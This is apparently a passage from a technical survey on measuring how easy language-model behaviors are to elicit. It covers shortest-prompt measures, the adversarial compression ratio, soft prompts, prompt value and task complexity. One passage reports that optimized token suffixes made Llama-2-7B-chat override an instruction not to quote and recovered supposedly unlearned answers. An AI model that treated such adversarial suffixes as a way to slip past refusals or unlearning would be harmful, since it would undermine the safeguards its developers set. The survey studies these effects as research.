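| Asking which of two sentences is more plausible | 63% | 84% |
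| Asking whether one sentence is plausible | 14% | 46% |

(Chance is 50 percent in the first two rows and 25 percent in the last, where the model has to judge both sentences of a pair correctly.)

The base model's probabilities contained information that none of the questions brought out, so a question that is clear to a person may be a poor prompt for a base model. After instruction tuning, the best question gave better results than the probabilities, though a slightly different question still gave poor results.

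These studies show that likelihood works well under controlled conditions. The two sentences in a pair have the same context and nearly the same length and wording, so most of the usual distortions cancel out. But the comparison only measures which sentence the model rates as more plausible, not how much prompting it would take to make the model write the less plausible one. Kauf and colleagues' second experiment illustrates this. "She had a little beak" is odd to write about a girl, but much less odd after a sentence saying that she had dressed up as a canary. The models' probabilities mostly changed in the expected direction when the context changed in this way.

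### Low likelihood before and after a request

These results support a distinction between outputs that are unlikely because nothing in the context calls for them and outputs that remain unlikely after a clear request. Gemma 4 12B's decorative symbols are of the first kind, since one instruction made them appear nearly every time. So is the invented captain, whose 10 bits of rarity disappear when the text introduces him. The uncommon words in the cipher task are of the second kind, at least for Llama 3 8B with the prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried.

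To tell the two apart, we need to compare the behavior rate before and after the request. We can't use the likelihood of a single long answer instead, because it hardly changes even when the prompt introduces the captain. In the cipher task, though, only one string is correct, so its likelihood is practically the same as the behavior rate.

The request also has to suit the model. A base model usually needs a text that the desired output would naturally continue, such as a story that has just introduced the captain, rather than an instruction addressed to an assistant. If the rate stays low, it is worth trying other forms of request before concluding that the behavior is hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues' prompts already stated the acronym task clearly, yet accuracy more than tripled with one added sentence.

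## The length of the shortest prompt as a measure

A behavior rate measured after one request depends partly on how good the request was. To remove that dependence, we can consider every possible prompt and look for the shortest eliciting prompt, which is the one with the fewest tokens that raises the behavior rate above a stated threshold. Its length is the most direct alternative to likelihood as a measure of reachability, although we can rarely calculate it exactly.

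### Defining the measure

The length is a definite number only once we have specified five things:

- the model M, including whether it samples its tokens or always takes the most probable one
- the behavior, as a set S(x) of outputs that count for each input x
- the distribution D of inputs, such as questions, for which the behavior should appear
- the threshold θ that the behavior rate must reach
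- the set U of allowed prompts, which might contain all token strings or only readable ones.

If |u| is the number of tokens in a prompt u, the measure is

ℓ = min |u|, over all prompts u in U for which the average of P(S(x) | u, x) over D is at least θ.

The length is zero if the behavior reaches the threshold without a prompt, and infinite if no allowed prompt can bring it to the threshold. Bhargava and colleagues' experiment was a special case in which D contained a single article opening, S was one token, and the model always emitted the most likely token.

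Each of these choices can change the result. In the captain example, a threshold of 1 percent requires a prompt that provides only 3.4 bits of evidence, compared with 16.6 bits for 99 percent. A threshold of 0.05 percent requires no prompt, because the captain already speaks more often than that. The choice of inputs matters because a prompt written for one question could contain part of the answer, which isn't possible for a prompt that has to work for thousands of different questions.

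This measure avoids the three errors of raw likelihood. The prompt only has to select the speaker, so its length doesn't depend on whether the captain's answers run to 20 tokens or 2,000. The behavior rate includes every wording of the behavior. And because the minimum is taken over every allowed context, a behavior doesn't look hard to reach just because the original question didn't suggest it.

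The minimum is hard to find. Any prompt that works proves that ℓ is no greater than that prompt's length, but a lower bound requires ruling out every shorter prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 prompts of one token, 2.5 billion of two and 125 trillion of three. A program could test all the one-token prompts and perhaps prove that one token is not enough. For much longer prompts, a search can only give an upper bound, and a better search may lower it.

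Even the upper bound needs checking if the search estimates behavior rates from samples. Suppose a program draws ten answers for each prompt and accepts any prompt for which at least five show the behavior. A prompt with a true rate of 20 percent passes this test about 3 percent of the time. If the program tries 1,000 such prompts, about 33 will seem to reach 50 percent. Testing an accepted prompt again on fresh samples catches most of these false successes.

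### The adversarial compression ratio

Researchers have already used the shortest prompt to study one narrow behavior, the reproduction of an exact text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, wanted a test for whether a model has memorized a passage, with copyright disputes in mind. They define the adversarial compression ratio of a text y as

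ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|,

where x* is the shortest prompt after which the model, always taking its most probable next token, produces exactly y. A ratio above 1 means that the prompt is shorter than the text. In their experiments they count such a text as memorized, on the grounds that the missing information must be in the model's weights.

They considered perplexity but rejected it because token counts are easier to explain to a court, and because a developer can change a text's perplexity by rescaling the output probabilities without changing which token is most likely.

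The search starts with five random tokens and improves them with greedy coordinate gradient, the method that Bhargava and colleagues used for their longer prompts. If the resulting prompt makes the model produce the text, the search repeats with one token fewer; otherwise, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the search took between a few minutes and about ten hours per text on one graphics processor.

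Most of the experiments used Pythia, a family of base models with public training data. For Pythia-1.4B, 100 famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47 percent had a ratio above 1. When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the quotations, the average fell to 0.68 and the share above 1 fell to 11 percent. The ratio therefore mostly reflects memory of the exact wording. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data had ratios between those of the quotations and unseen text. Larger models had ratios above 1 for more quotations.

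The ratio never exceeded 1 in two control sets, one of random tokens and one of sentences from news articles published after the models' training. We learn little about the models from the random tokens. There are about 50,000 times as many strings of n tokens as there are shorter prompts, and each prompt produces only one output, so at most one random string in 50,000 could have a shorter prompt in any model. The news sentences are a better test. Even if each of their tokens had a surprisal of 4 bits, there would be few enough plausible sentences that each could have its own prompt a quarter as long. The search found no prompt shorter than the sentence itself, so either the models don't match prompts to sentences that efficiently or the search missed the shorter prompts.

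The ratio was most informative when developers had tried to make a model forget something. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors and then trained it to unlearn 5 percent of them. After 16 steps, the model no longer reproduced any of the unlearned answers when given the question. But for a considerable share of those answers, a prompt shorter than the answer still produced it. Llama-2-7B-chat, a post-trained model, refused to supply a famous quotation when instructed not to give any, but adding a few optimized tokens after the user's request brought the quotation back. In both cases, the text seemed to be gone when tested with ordinary prompts, but a short, unusual prompt could still produce it.

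### A quotation from after the training cutoff

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, question whether a ratio above 1 is evidence of memorization. They applied the method to Llama 2 13B, a base model from 2023. They found a 14-token prompt for a familiar 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take," which gives a ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. That ratio is 1.05, although the model cannot have seen the remark.

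This is a single counterexample with a margin of one token, and it passed an easier test than the original one. Cooper and colleagues required the target's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 given the prompt. For 23 tokens, that guarantees a probability of only 0.9²³, or about 9 percent, for the whole quotation. The threshold also doesn't ensure that each token is the model's top choice.

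They changed the test because the original software could mark a prompt as successful when it did not generate the target. The software checks whether each token of the target would be the model's top choice if all the earlier tokens were correct. In theory, this is equivalent to generating the text, but the search stops as soon as the right tokens are barely ahead, and tiny rounding differences can then change the output. In 16 runs on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, Cooper and colleagues found 11 of these false successes. They don't claim that this affected the published results.

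The Brunson quotation is a false positive for memorization. It still counts as reachable if the prompt makes the quotation likely, because a behavior can be easy to reach even if the model has never seen an example of it. However, the prompt contains many of the quotation's words, so it is unclear how much the model contributed.

### Copying, unreadable prompts and thresholds

The Brunson prompt includes "allowed", "worst", "think", "go do about" and "possible scenario", all from the target. A model that can copy and rearrange text relies less on memory when the prompt supplies part of the answer. Some of the original results have the same weakness. For the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, Schwarzschild and colleagues report a four-token prompt that contains "TOBE". Their two-token prompt for a quotation that begins with "Imperfection" ends in "imper".

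Cooper and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, replacing the prompt's length |x*| with |x*| + λo, where o is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and λ is the penalty for each one. Any total penalty of more than one token would bring the Brunson ratio below 1. The Gretzky prompt reuses none of the target's words, so its ratio would stay the same. For broad behaviors, a varied set of inputs provides some protection against such reuse, because one short prompt can't contain the captain's answers to thousands of different questions.

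The optimized prompts are also unreadable. They mix punctuation with fragments of words from several languages, and a person would be unlikely to write them. They are still valid, because an attacker with access to the weights could use them and a prompt can work without resembling anything in the training text. But they don't show how easily an ordinary user could get the behavior, and it's hard to tell why they work. If U contains only readable text, the shortest prompt may be much longer. The two lengths measure different things, so a study should report which prompts it allowed.

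Another problem is that the cutoff at a ratio of 1, though simple, has no special connection with memory. A chat model asked to count from 1 to 1,000 produces thousands of tokens from a prompt of only a few, and Schwarzschild and colleagues exclude such cases from their claims. They also compared each ratio with the one achieved by Smaz, a program for compressing short English texts. Far fewer texts counted as memorized under that stricter cutoff.

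Cooper and colleagues propose to set the threshold by running the same procedure on similar text from outside the training data. In an extreme case that shows why, they gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a post-trained model, passages to repeat exactly. It repeated 70.1 percent of those from its training data and 70.6 percent of those written later, so success at this task is not evidence of memorization. In a more realistic test, the base version continued Wikipedia passages from its training data with the exact next ten tokens 7.54 percent of the time. Its results on passages written later suggest that about a quarter of that success rate could be due to predictability.

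A probability high enough to show that a model memorized a passage may still be far too low for the model to generate it in a practical number of attempts. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. Passages covering 68.5 percent of the older book had a higher probability than anything in the newer one, excluding the newer book's quotations of earlier texts. Passages covering only 12.3 percent of the older book were likely enough to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. The least probable of the memorized passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

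### What a token should cost

Measuring a prompt by its length counts every token equally, but a single token can carry a lot of information. A choice from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can carry log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. The captain has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰, so an ideal code would need only 10 bits to select him, which could fit in one token. In such a code, one token might stand for the captain, another for a tax lawyer and a third for a child writing to her grandmother.

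Ordinary language doesn't work like this. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, and sentences repeat and confirm what earlier words already suggest. A readable introduction of the captain takes perhaps ten tokens. (The 15.6 bits measure how many alternatives a token can distinguish. The evidence that it provides for a persona can be larger or smaller, and a word used only by sea captains might provide far more.)

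Suppose that each extra token of a persona's own text provides at least β bits of evidence for that persona on average, whatever came before. Then some prompt of at most about [log₂(1/w) + log₂(q/(1 − q))]/β tokens raises the persona from a small prior weight w to a weight of q. For the captain, with q at 99 percent and β at 2 bits, this bound is nine tokens.

We could measure each prompt by its surprisal instead of its token count, so that a prompt the model might have written anyway would score low. The table compares the surprisals of four invented prompts that each make the captain speak.

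| Prompt | Tokens | At 15.6 bits per token | Own surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token that happens to work as a code | 1 | 15.6 | 20 |
| "The captain lowered his telescope and replied:" | 10 | 156 | 40 |
| Ten optimized nonsense tokens | 10 | 156 | 170 |
| A captain's full answer with a request to repeat it | 210 | 3,276 | 430 |

The readable line and the nonsense have the same number of tokens, but their surprisals differ by 130 bits. This is typical, since tokens chosen at random have an average surprisal of at least 15.6 bits each under any model. Measuring prompts by surprisal also discourages copying the answer into the prompt, because a prompt that contains the answer has at least roughly as much surprisal as the answer itself.

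The disadvantage is that likelihood partly returns. Adding the surprisal of the behavior after the prompt gives

−log₂ P(u) − log₂ P(S | u) = −log₂ P(u followed by S),

which is the surprisal of the prompt and the behavior together. The behavior is still a set, so the 400 bits for the wording of the captain's answer do not come back. But the prompt is a single string, and it has the old problems: longer prompts cost more, and a hundred equally good ways of introducing a captain share the probability between them. The readable line costs 40 bits even though the captain appears without any prompt at a cost of 10.

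If the prompt is the opening of an answer that counts as the captain's, the total can't be less than 10 bits, because the chance that the model writes this opening and continues as a captain can't exceed its chance of answering as a captain in any way. Measured by surprisal, then, prompting offers no advantage over repeated sampling. In practice it does, because the person who writes a prompt doesn't have to wait for the model to produce it by chance. Surprisal is a reasonable measure of how likely such a prompt is to turn up in ordinary text, but the effort needed to find one deliberately depends on the search.

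### Finding the best prompt in small models

In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied models with a two-symbol vocabulary, because exhaustive search is impossible for large vocabularies. They could test every prompt up to a certain length and, in some cases, compare the trained networks with the exact Bayesian answer.

In one experiment, the training data came from coins that land heads either 20 or 70 percent of the time, and the task was to make the model predict a 70 percent coin. The best prompt is all heads, because each head provides 1.8 bits of evidence for the 70 percent coin and each tail provides 1.4 bits against it. Five heads provide 9.0 bits, while seven heads and three tails, which look more like flips of a 70 percent coin, provide only 8.4. The shorter prompt works better although it is a poor example of the task. Someone who didn't know that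 the training data contained only two kinds of coin would find this hard to explain.

A larger experiment used a gambling game with two slot machines, each with an unknown probability of paying out. Wenliang and colleagues trained models on records of players with different levels of skill. Each record started with eight moves and their outcomes, followed by 300 moves by the same player on new machines. The first eight moves could show how skilled the player was, but not which of the new machines was better. The researchers wanted to find the opening that made the model play best.

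The best openings showed little exploration and mostly stayed with the machine that paid more, and they led to higher earnings than expert demonstrations did. The best prompt matched the earnings from expert demonstrations at only a quarter of their length. Demonstrations can therefore make a behavior seem harder to reach than it is.

The program tried every prompt, but many performed almost equally well, and chance variation in the test games could put the wrong one first. With 100,000 games to estimate each prompt's earnings, the search identified a truly best prompt only about 80 percent of the time. This matters less for the measure ℓ than for interpreting the winning prompt, because near-tied prompts often have the same length. It matters for ℓ when a small difference in performance decides whether a short prompt passes the threshold.

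Wenliang and colleagues also doubt earlier reports that short prompts work better than long ones, because there are so many more long prompts that a limited search is less likely to find the good ones. Their results come mainly from very simple data, so they don't predict how long the best prompts for a large language model would be. In a smaller test with movie reviews and language models such as GPT-2, they compared prompts that another model had written. With 250 reviews, the best prompt was rarely the same as with the full data, and it took about 1,700 reviews for the two to match half the time.

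### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is made of trained vectors instead of words. A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it, so a program can skip the tokens and adjust the vectors directly, without changing the model's parameters. Small changes to a vector cause small changes in the output, which makes searching for vectors much easier than searching for words.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the number of vectors as a measure of how far a model is from a behavior. The conditional distance is

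C(M, D, T) = min n, such that L(M, D, n) ≤ T,

where L is the loss with n trained vectors, D is the distribution of the training examples and T is the target loss. The loss is the average surprisal per token of the desired output, measured with natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. If there is no obvious target, Nordby looks for saturation, the smallest n at which one more vector lowers the loss by no more than a small amount ε. (The printed formula subtracts the losses in the opposite order, so any improvement would count as saturation.)

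The experiments tested small Pythia base models on tasks that included repeating a given string, predicting the token eight places ahead instead of the next one, finding a path through a small maze, and predicting moves in chess games. The table shows losses for the 410-million-parameter model, except for chess, where the largest model tested had 160 million parameters.

| Vectors | Repeat 1 token | Repeat 9 tokens | Predict 8 ahead | Maze | Chess |
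|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 15.46 | 12.3 | 3.69 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 7.48 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 7.26 | 0.635 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.557 | 7.16 | 0.544 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.0023 | 7.10 | 0.588 | 1.01 |

Repeating a single token is close to what the model already does. One vector was nearly enough, and four reduced the loss almost to zero. On chess, the loss kept falling up to 1,024 vectors, where it was 0.91, but the models still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the vectors were combining general mechanisms to improve features such as the format of the moves, and that the models had little hidden ability at chess.

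Early saturation may mean that a behavior is easy to reach or that prompting can't do much for it, and the remaining loss helps distinguish the two. When the 410-million-parameter model had to predict eight tokens ahead, one vector achieved most of the possible improvement, but the model still performed the task very badly, with a remaining loss of more than 7 nats (about 10 bits) per token. Judged by saturation alone, the task would look nearly as easy to reach as repeating a token.

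The maze results show that the search for vectors is imperfect too. Sixteen vectors gave a lower loss than 64, although a longer prompt should be able to do at least about as well. Nordby had too little computing power to continue most runs until the loss stopped falling, so the distances are upper bounds, like the prompt lengths found for words.

Another experiment tested whether a soft prompt could undo the conversational training of TinyLlama-1.1B's chat version. On ordinary web text, the chat model had a loss of 2.334, compared with 2.310 for the original model. When each model had a soft prompt of 64 vectors, the losses were 2.294 and 2.285, so the gap had shrunk by nearly two-thirds. In samples, the prompted chat model still produced dialogues more readily than the original did.

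Vectors and tokens aren't interchangeable units, because a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers takes up 16,384 bits, about a thousand times as much information as the choice of a token. Not all of these bits affect the output, but it may take many words to produce the same behavior as one vector, and there may be no word prompt that can do it. Soft prompts are most useful for comparing tasks within one model, or for finding out whether any input could bring out a behavior.

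### How many texts a prompt can produce

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derived a limit on what even soft prompts can do. They call a text accessible if some prompt makes the model produce exactly that text when it always takes the most probable token. The limit follows from counting:

1. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a model can't distinguish two values closer together than some small ε.
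2. If each number in a soft prompt lies between −r and r, it has at most about 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values.
3. A prompt of m vectors with d numbers each therefore has at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable versions, and each version produces only one output.
4. A vocabulary V allows |V|ⁿ different texts of n tokens. When this exceeds the number of distinguishable prompts, some texts are inaccessible.

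Taking logarithms shows that this must happen once

n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln |V|.

The longest length at which every text could be accessible therefore grows at most linearly with the number of vectors. Each token beyond that length divides the largest possible share of accessible texts by |V|. An inaccessible text can't have a probability above 50 percent after any prompt with that many vectors, because each of its tokens would then be the model's top choice and the text would be accessible.

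Meyer and colleagues tested this with cramming, a procedure that Kuratov and others introduced in 2025. It keeps the model unchanged and trains a few vectors to make one exact text as likely as possible. An attempt succeeds only if the model then generates every token of that text correctly from the vectors. Meyer and colleagues used one to five vectors, and their targets were passages from old books and random strings of tokens. They tried 20 targets for each combination of text length and number of vectors.

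For each number of vectors, nearly all attempts succeeded up to a certain length, and then the success rate dropped sharply. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, with a correlation above 0.99 for both kinds of text. Book passages could be longer than random strings for the same number of vectors, probably because the model can predict part of a natural text and the vectors only have to supply the rest.

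Across seven models, the theoretical limit allowed 7.8 to 20 times as much text per vector as the experiments achieved for book passages. Accounting for which vectors the models use and how unevenly they favor different tokens reduced this to 4.6 to 10.8 times. The limit predicts the linear growth well but overestimates how much text fits in each vector. Some of the difference may come from vectors that training failed to find.

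These limits apply to exact texts and are much less restrictive for behaviors, because any of the captain's answers would count as the behavior. This is also why the adversarial compression ratio doesn't measure how reachable a broad behavior is. Its prompt has to elicit the exact wording, so most of the information that lowers the text's likelihood has to come from the prompt or the model's memory.

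### A prompt for every computable behavior

According to *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026), a language model can carry out any algorithm if it receives a suitable prompt. This seems to contradict the counting argument, particularly since Meyer and colleagues also prove a version of their limit in which a model can produce only a finite number of different texts, however long the prompt is.

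Lewandowski and colleagues used a Lag system, an old and very simple kind of computer. It reads the first two symbols of a working string, looks up a rule, writes one or two new symbols at the end of the string, and moves one symbol forward. One set of 1,857 rules can simulate any other computer if the starting string contains the right program. An automated search found a system prompt that made Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a post-trained model, follow all of these rules correctly.

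The two results make different assumptions about memory. In the universal scheme, the working string can grow without limit, and a simple loop outside the model shows it two symbols at a time. The model never has to distinguish more than 1,857 situations, so its finite precision doesn't matter. In Meyer and colleagues' argument, the model has to produce the whole output from a prompt that it processes all at once, and it can distinguish only a limited number of prompts. Their limit for prompts of any length also assumes that the model can't tell two prompts apart if their vectors have nearly the same overall distribution. As support, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed on longer ones. That agrees with the limit, but a model trained only on shorter strings might fail for other reasons.

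Universality is also too weak to measure reachability. Lewandowski and colleagues found that even networks with random parameters could follow all 1,857 rules if they were above a minimum size. These networks needed no system prompt, but a separate program had to learn a code for each network that translated symbols into inputs and outputs. If an untrained network can compute everything in principle, the existence of a prompt does not show what a model has learned from its training text. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves programmability, which they define as how easy it is to find a suitable prompt.

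A prompt can also succeed because it contains the instructions for the entire behavior, as the starting string does in the universal scheme. The model then only carries them out, so a fair measure must also count the length of the instructions, as measures based on program length are meant to do.

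## Description complexity relative to the model

Counting every instruction a model needs leads to Kolmogorov complexity, the standard definition of how much information a single string contains. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) defines it as the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer (one that can simulate any other) output the string and halt. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A typical random string has no program much shorter than itself.

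The choice of computer changes the complexity by at most a constant that is the same for every string, since a program can include a simulator of the other computer. But the constant may be thousands of bits, so the guarantee is little use for short descriptions. No algorithm can compute the complexity of every string, and finding a short program gives only an upper bound, as with prompts.

The definition does not mention a language model, but one can be included either by replacing the computer that runs the program with the model or by giving an ordinary program access to the model's weights. The choice matters a great deal for reachability.

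### The model as the computer

*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) uses the language model and its sampling procedure as the computer. Sampling uses random numbers that determine the output, and Pass combines them into a single number between 0 and 1. Each possible output has its own interval within that range, with a length equal to the output's probability, and the model produces the output whose interval contains the number.

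A program consists of the first few binary digits of the random number. A program of m digits restricts the number to an interval of length 2^(−m). If this interval lies entirely inside an output's interval, the program forces that output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.3, which corresponds to 1.74 bits, and its interval runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Two digits can only select a quarter of the range, and none of the four quarters fits inside the output's interval. The digits 100 select the interval from 0.5 to 0.625, which does fit, so the shortest program has 3 bits.

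If K_M(z | p) is the length of the shortest program that forces the output z after the prompt p, then

0 ≤ K_M(z | p) − [−log₂ P(z | p)] < 2.

The program can't be shorter than the surprisal, because its interval would then be longer than the output's and couldn't fit inside it. For the upper limit, we divide the range into equal cells of length 2^(−m), using the smallest m for which a cell is at most half as long as the output's interval. At least one whole cell then fits inside the interval, and because m is the smallest that works, each cell is more than a quarter as long as the interval. Halving the cell length adds one bit to the program, so the program is less than 2 bits longer than the surprisal.

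The description length of an exact string is therefore almost the same as its likelihood, and it has the same faults. The captain's 410-bit answer, for example, requires a program of 410 or 411 bits.

The program can be much shorter if it only has to bring about the behavior. In the earlier example where each token was twice as probable in the captain's voice, 15 tokens were enough to identify him. Those tokens have a surprisal of about 40 bits, so a program of about that length can force the opening and sample the rest from the model. Its length is the same whether the answer has 200 tokens or 2,000. It is still longer than the captain's own 10 bits because it selects one particular opening out of many.

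### What a prompt is worth

In Kolmogorov's theory, the information that p provides about z is the complexity of z minus its complexity when p is available. Pass replaces both complexities with surprisals and defines the value of a prompt as

value(p; z) = log₂ [P(z | p) / P(z)].

Each bit of value means that the prompt doubles the probability of the output. The line about the captain's telescope has a value of 10 bits, because the 400 bits that come from length and wording appear in both terms and cancel. Pass notes that Xie and others divide the value by the unprompted surprisal to estimate how much a person contributed to an AI-assisted text. This ratio does depend on length and wording, so the captain's line would score 2.4 percent for an answer of 200 tokens and 0.25 percent for one of 2,000.

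Pass objects to using a prompt's token count as a measure of its value, since a short hint may be decisive and a long prompt useless. One token can raise the probability of a long output by hundreds of bits, much as a short key can unlock a long encrypted message. A prompt can also have negative value, because a language model may not ignore a misleading prompt, whereas an ordinary program can easily ignore unhelpful input.

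Prompt length can still measure reachability despite this objection, because it counts tokens as effort and the behavior rate measures the benefit separately. Prompt value is easy to compute, with one pass of the model over the output with the prompt and one without. But it takes the prompt as given, so we can't use it to tell how hard the prompt was to find or whether a better one exists. It also depends on the exact output. If the captain's answer mentions a storm, a prompt that mentions a storm gains value even if it makes the captain no more likely to speak.

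### Charging for thinking

Many newer models write a chain of thought before they answer. A hint may help these models mainly by shortening that reasoning, and comparing only their immediate answers would miss this effect. Pass therefore adds a penalty for computation, following Leonid Levin, who in 1973 combined a program's length with the logarithm of its running time.

The calculation has four steps:

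1. Sample a chain of thought H from the model after the context y.
2. Cut H off after t tokens and calculate the surprisal of the answer z at that point.
3. Add log₂ κ(t), where κ(t) is the cost of the computation in tokens, and find the t that gives the lowest total.
4. Repeat this for many chains of thought and take the median.

For one chain of thought, the total is

min over t of [−log₂ P(z | y, first t tokens of H) + log₂ κ(t)].

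The prompt's value is the median without the prompt minus the median with it. If the value is b bits, reproducing the answer typically takes 2^b times as many tokens without the prompt. Suppose a model needs 1,024 tokens' worth of computation to bring the surprisal of an answer down to 1 bit, but only 256 with a hint. Adding the base-2 log of the token count to the surprisal gives 11 bits without the hint and 9 with it, so the hint is worth 2 bits and cuts the tokens needed to a quarter. Pass uses the median so that one very lucky chain of thought can't dominate the result.

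Pass tried the method on 12 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model rather than a base model. As the hint, he placed the first step of a correct solution at the start of the model's thinking. For each problem, he sampled 64 chains of thought with the hint and 64 without it, and he counted each token written 32 times as heavily as each token read.

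For six problems, the hint had a positive value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the cost. In five of these six, the hint made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer immediately, and helped only because the model then needed less thinking to make the answer probable. For the other six problems, the hint was harmful, made little difference, or helped at some percentiles and hurt at others. Pass presents the experiment as an illustration, and it can't be used to estimate how often the two measures disagree because he selected the first six problems for their positive values.

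He also recalculated the values with thinking counted at the lower rate used for reading. In several cases, the hint's benefit almost disappeared, which suggests the hint had mainly saved time. In others the benefit remained, so the hint seems to have put the model in a state where the right answer was more probable.

### Padding the target

Prompt value is easy to inflate. Suppose someone takes a proof written by a model, adds 20 random tokens without changing the mathematics, and calls the whole text the target. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt that supplies the random tokens gains about 312 bits of value without contributing anything to the proof. Pass argues that the measure is working as intended, since it describes whatever target we choose, and the difficulty is in choosing a sensible one.

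His preferred remedy is to replace the output with a standard form that has no room for padding. If a program can check the proof, the target can simply be the checker's verdict, "accept". The value of the prompt is then

log₂ (τ₀ / τ_p),

where τ₀ and τ_p are the median costs of reaching an accepted proof without and with the prompt. Where no checker exists, he suggests having a language model rewrite the target while preserving its meaning, in the hope that random padding would not survive. He has not tested this.

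A checker's verdict covers every acceptable output, so it handles alternative wordings the same way semantic likelihood does. But the median doesn't work for rare behaviors. Without a prompt, only one answer in 1,000 comes from a captain, so more than half of attempts fail and the median is infinite.

Pass also discusses a measure of search effort that Achille and Soatto proposed for tasks with a checker. It divides each possible budget by the chance of success within that budget, then takes the lowest result. If every answer takes 200 tokens, finding a captain takes about 205,000 tokens without the prompt and 200 with it. This is a 2¹⁰-fold difference, so the prompt is again worth 10 bits. Pass does not adopt this measure because it can depend on extremely rare successes, which might take an impractical number of samples to find.

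### The shortest program for a task

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and others proposed in 2023, holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training mostly teaches it which formats to use. Critics objected that "knowledge" and "abilities" were too vague to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition in terms of program length:

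C(T, δ | θ) = min length(P), over all programs P that use the weights θ and score at least δ on task T.

A task consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs, so the target is a behavior and not an exact string. The definition resembles that of the shortest eliciting prompt, but the program can do more than supply a prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare three kinds of program:

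- Prompt programs contain a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task.
- Data programs contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before using it.
- Weight programs contain the update itself, usually as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed.

The model itself compresses the text in these programs, so each prompt or training example takes as many bits as its surprisal. Weight updates normally take 16 bits per parameter.

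The main experiments used base versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. On GSM8K, the unadapted models solved 2.6 to 29.6 percent of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the accuracy of Olmo3 32B to 72.2 percent, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. The best results at following simple rules, such as writing only in lowercase, required programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes.

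Prompts mostly gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among those of middle length, and weight updates among the longest. Training data can specify a weight update compactly. The largest training set, for mathematics, took about 3 × 10⁷ bits, whereas even one bit for each of SmolLM3's parameters would take 3 × 10⁹.

The sizes include the Python script that runs the model, but not the software libraries it uses. For the prompt programs, the script takes up 3,704 bits. If the two half-kilobyte programs were prompt programs, as most of the shortest ones were, their prompts took up only about 650 and 290 bits. The measure is therefore too coarse for the captain, because the script would be far larger than the captain's introduction. Comparing such simple behaviors would require keeping the script fixed and counting only what changes.

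All the figures are upper bounds, and they exclude the work of finding the program. A short program is evidence about the model only if the task is hard without the model. Converting text to lowercase, for example, takes one line of code and no language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model contains about a task as the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model, but they had no good way to estimate the complexity without the model.

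After post-training, much shorter programs were enough. For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 3B and Olmo3 7B, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the results. To reach their best scores on GSM8K, the base version of Olmo3 7B needed 5 million bits and the base version of SmolLM3 needed about 50 billion, which is roughly a complete new set of weights. This comparison may overstate the general effect of post-training, because both models' post-training data included material for GSM8K and for the rule-following test.

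### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

Excess description length, the measure that Donoway and colleagues propose, estimates how much a model learns from its fine-tuning data. It is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test, summed over n training examples.

Here ℓᵢ is the surprisal of the answer to example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the average surprisal of answers to new examples after training ends. To calculate the sum, we only need the losses from the first pass through the data. Later passes add nothing to the sum, but they may lower L_test.

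Suppose Alice has the questions and answers, while Bob has only the questions. They start with identical models. Alice compresses each answer with the current model and sends it to Bob, and then both train their models on it in the same way. The sum is the total number of bits she sends. The second term is the number of bits the final model would need for the answers to n new questions. Subtracting it leaves the information the model has absorbed about the task in general. If the answers are random coin flips, each takes 1 bit before training and new ones still take 1 bit afterwards, so the EDL is zero however well the model memorizes the old ones.

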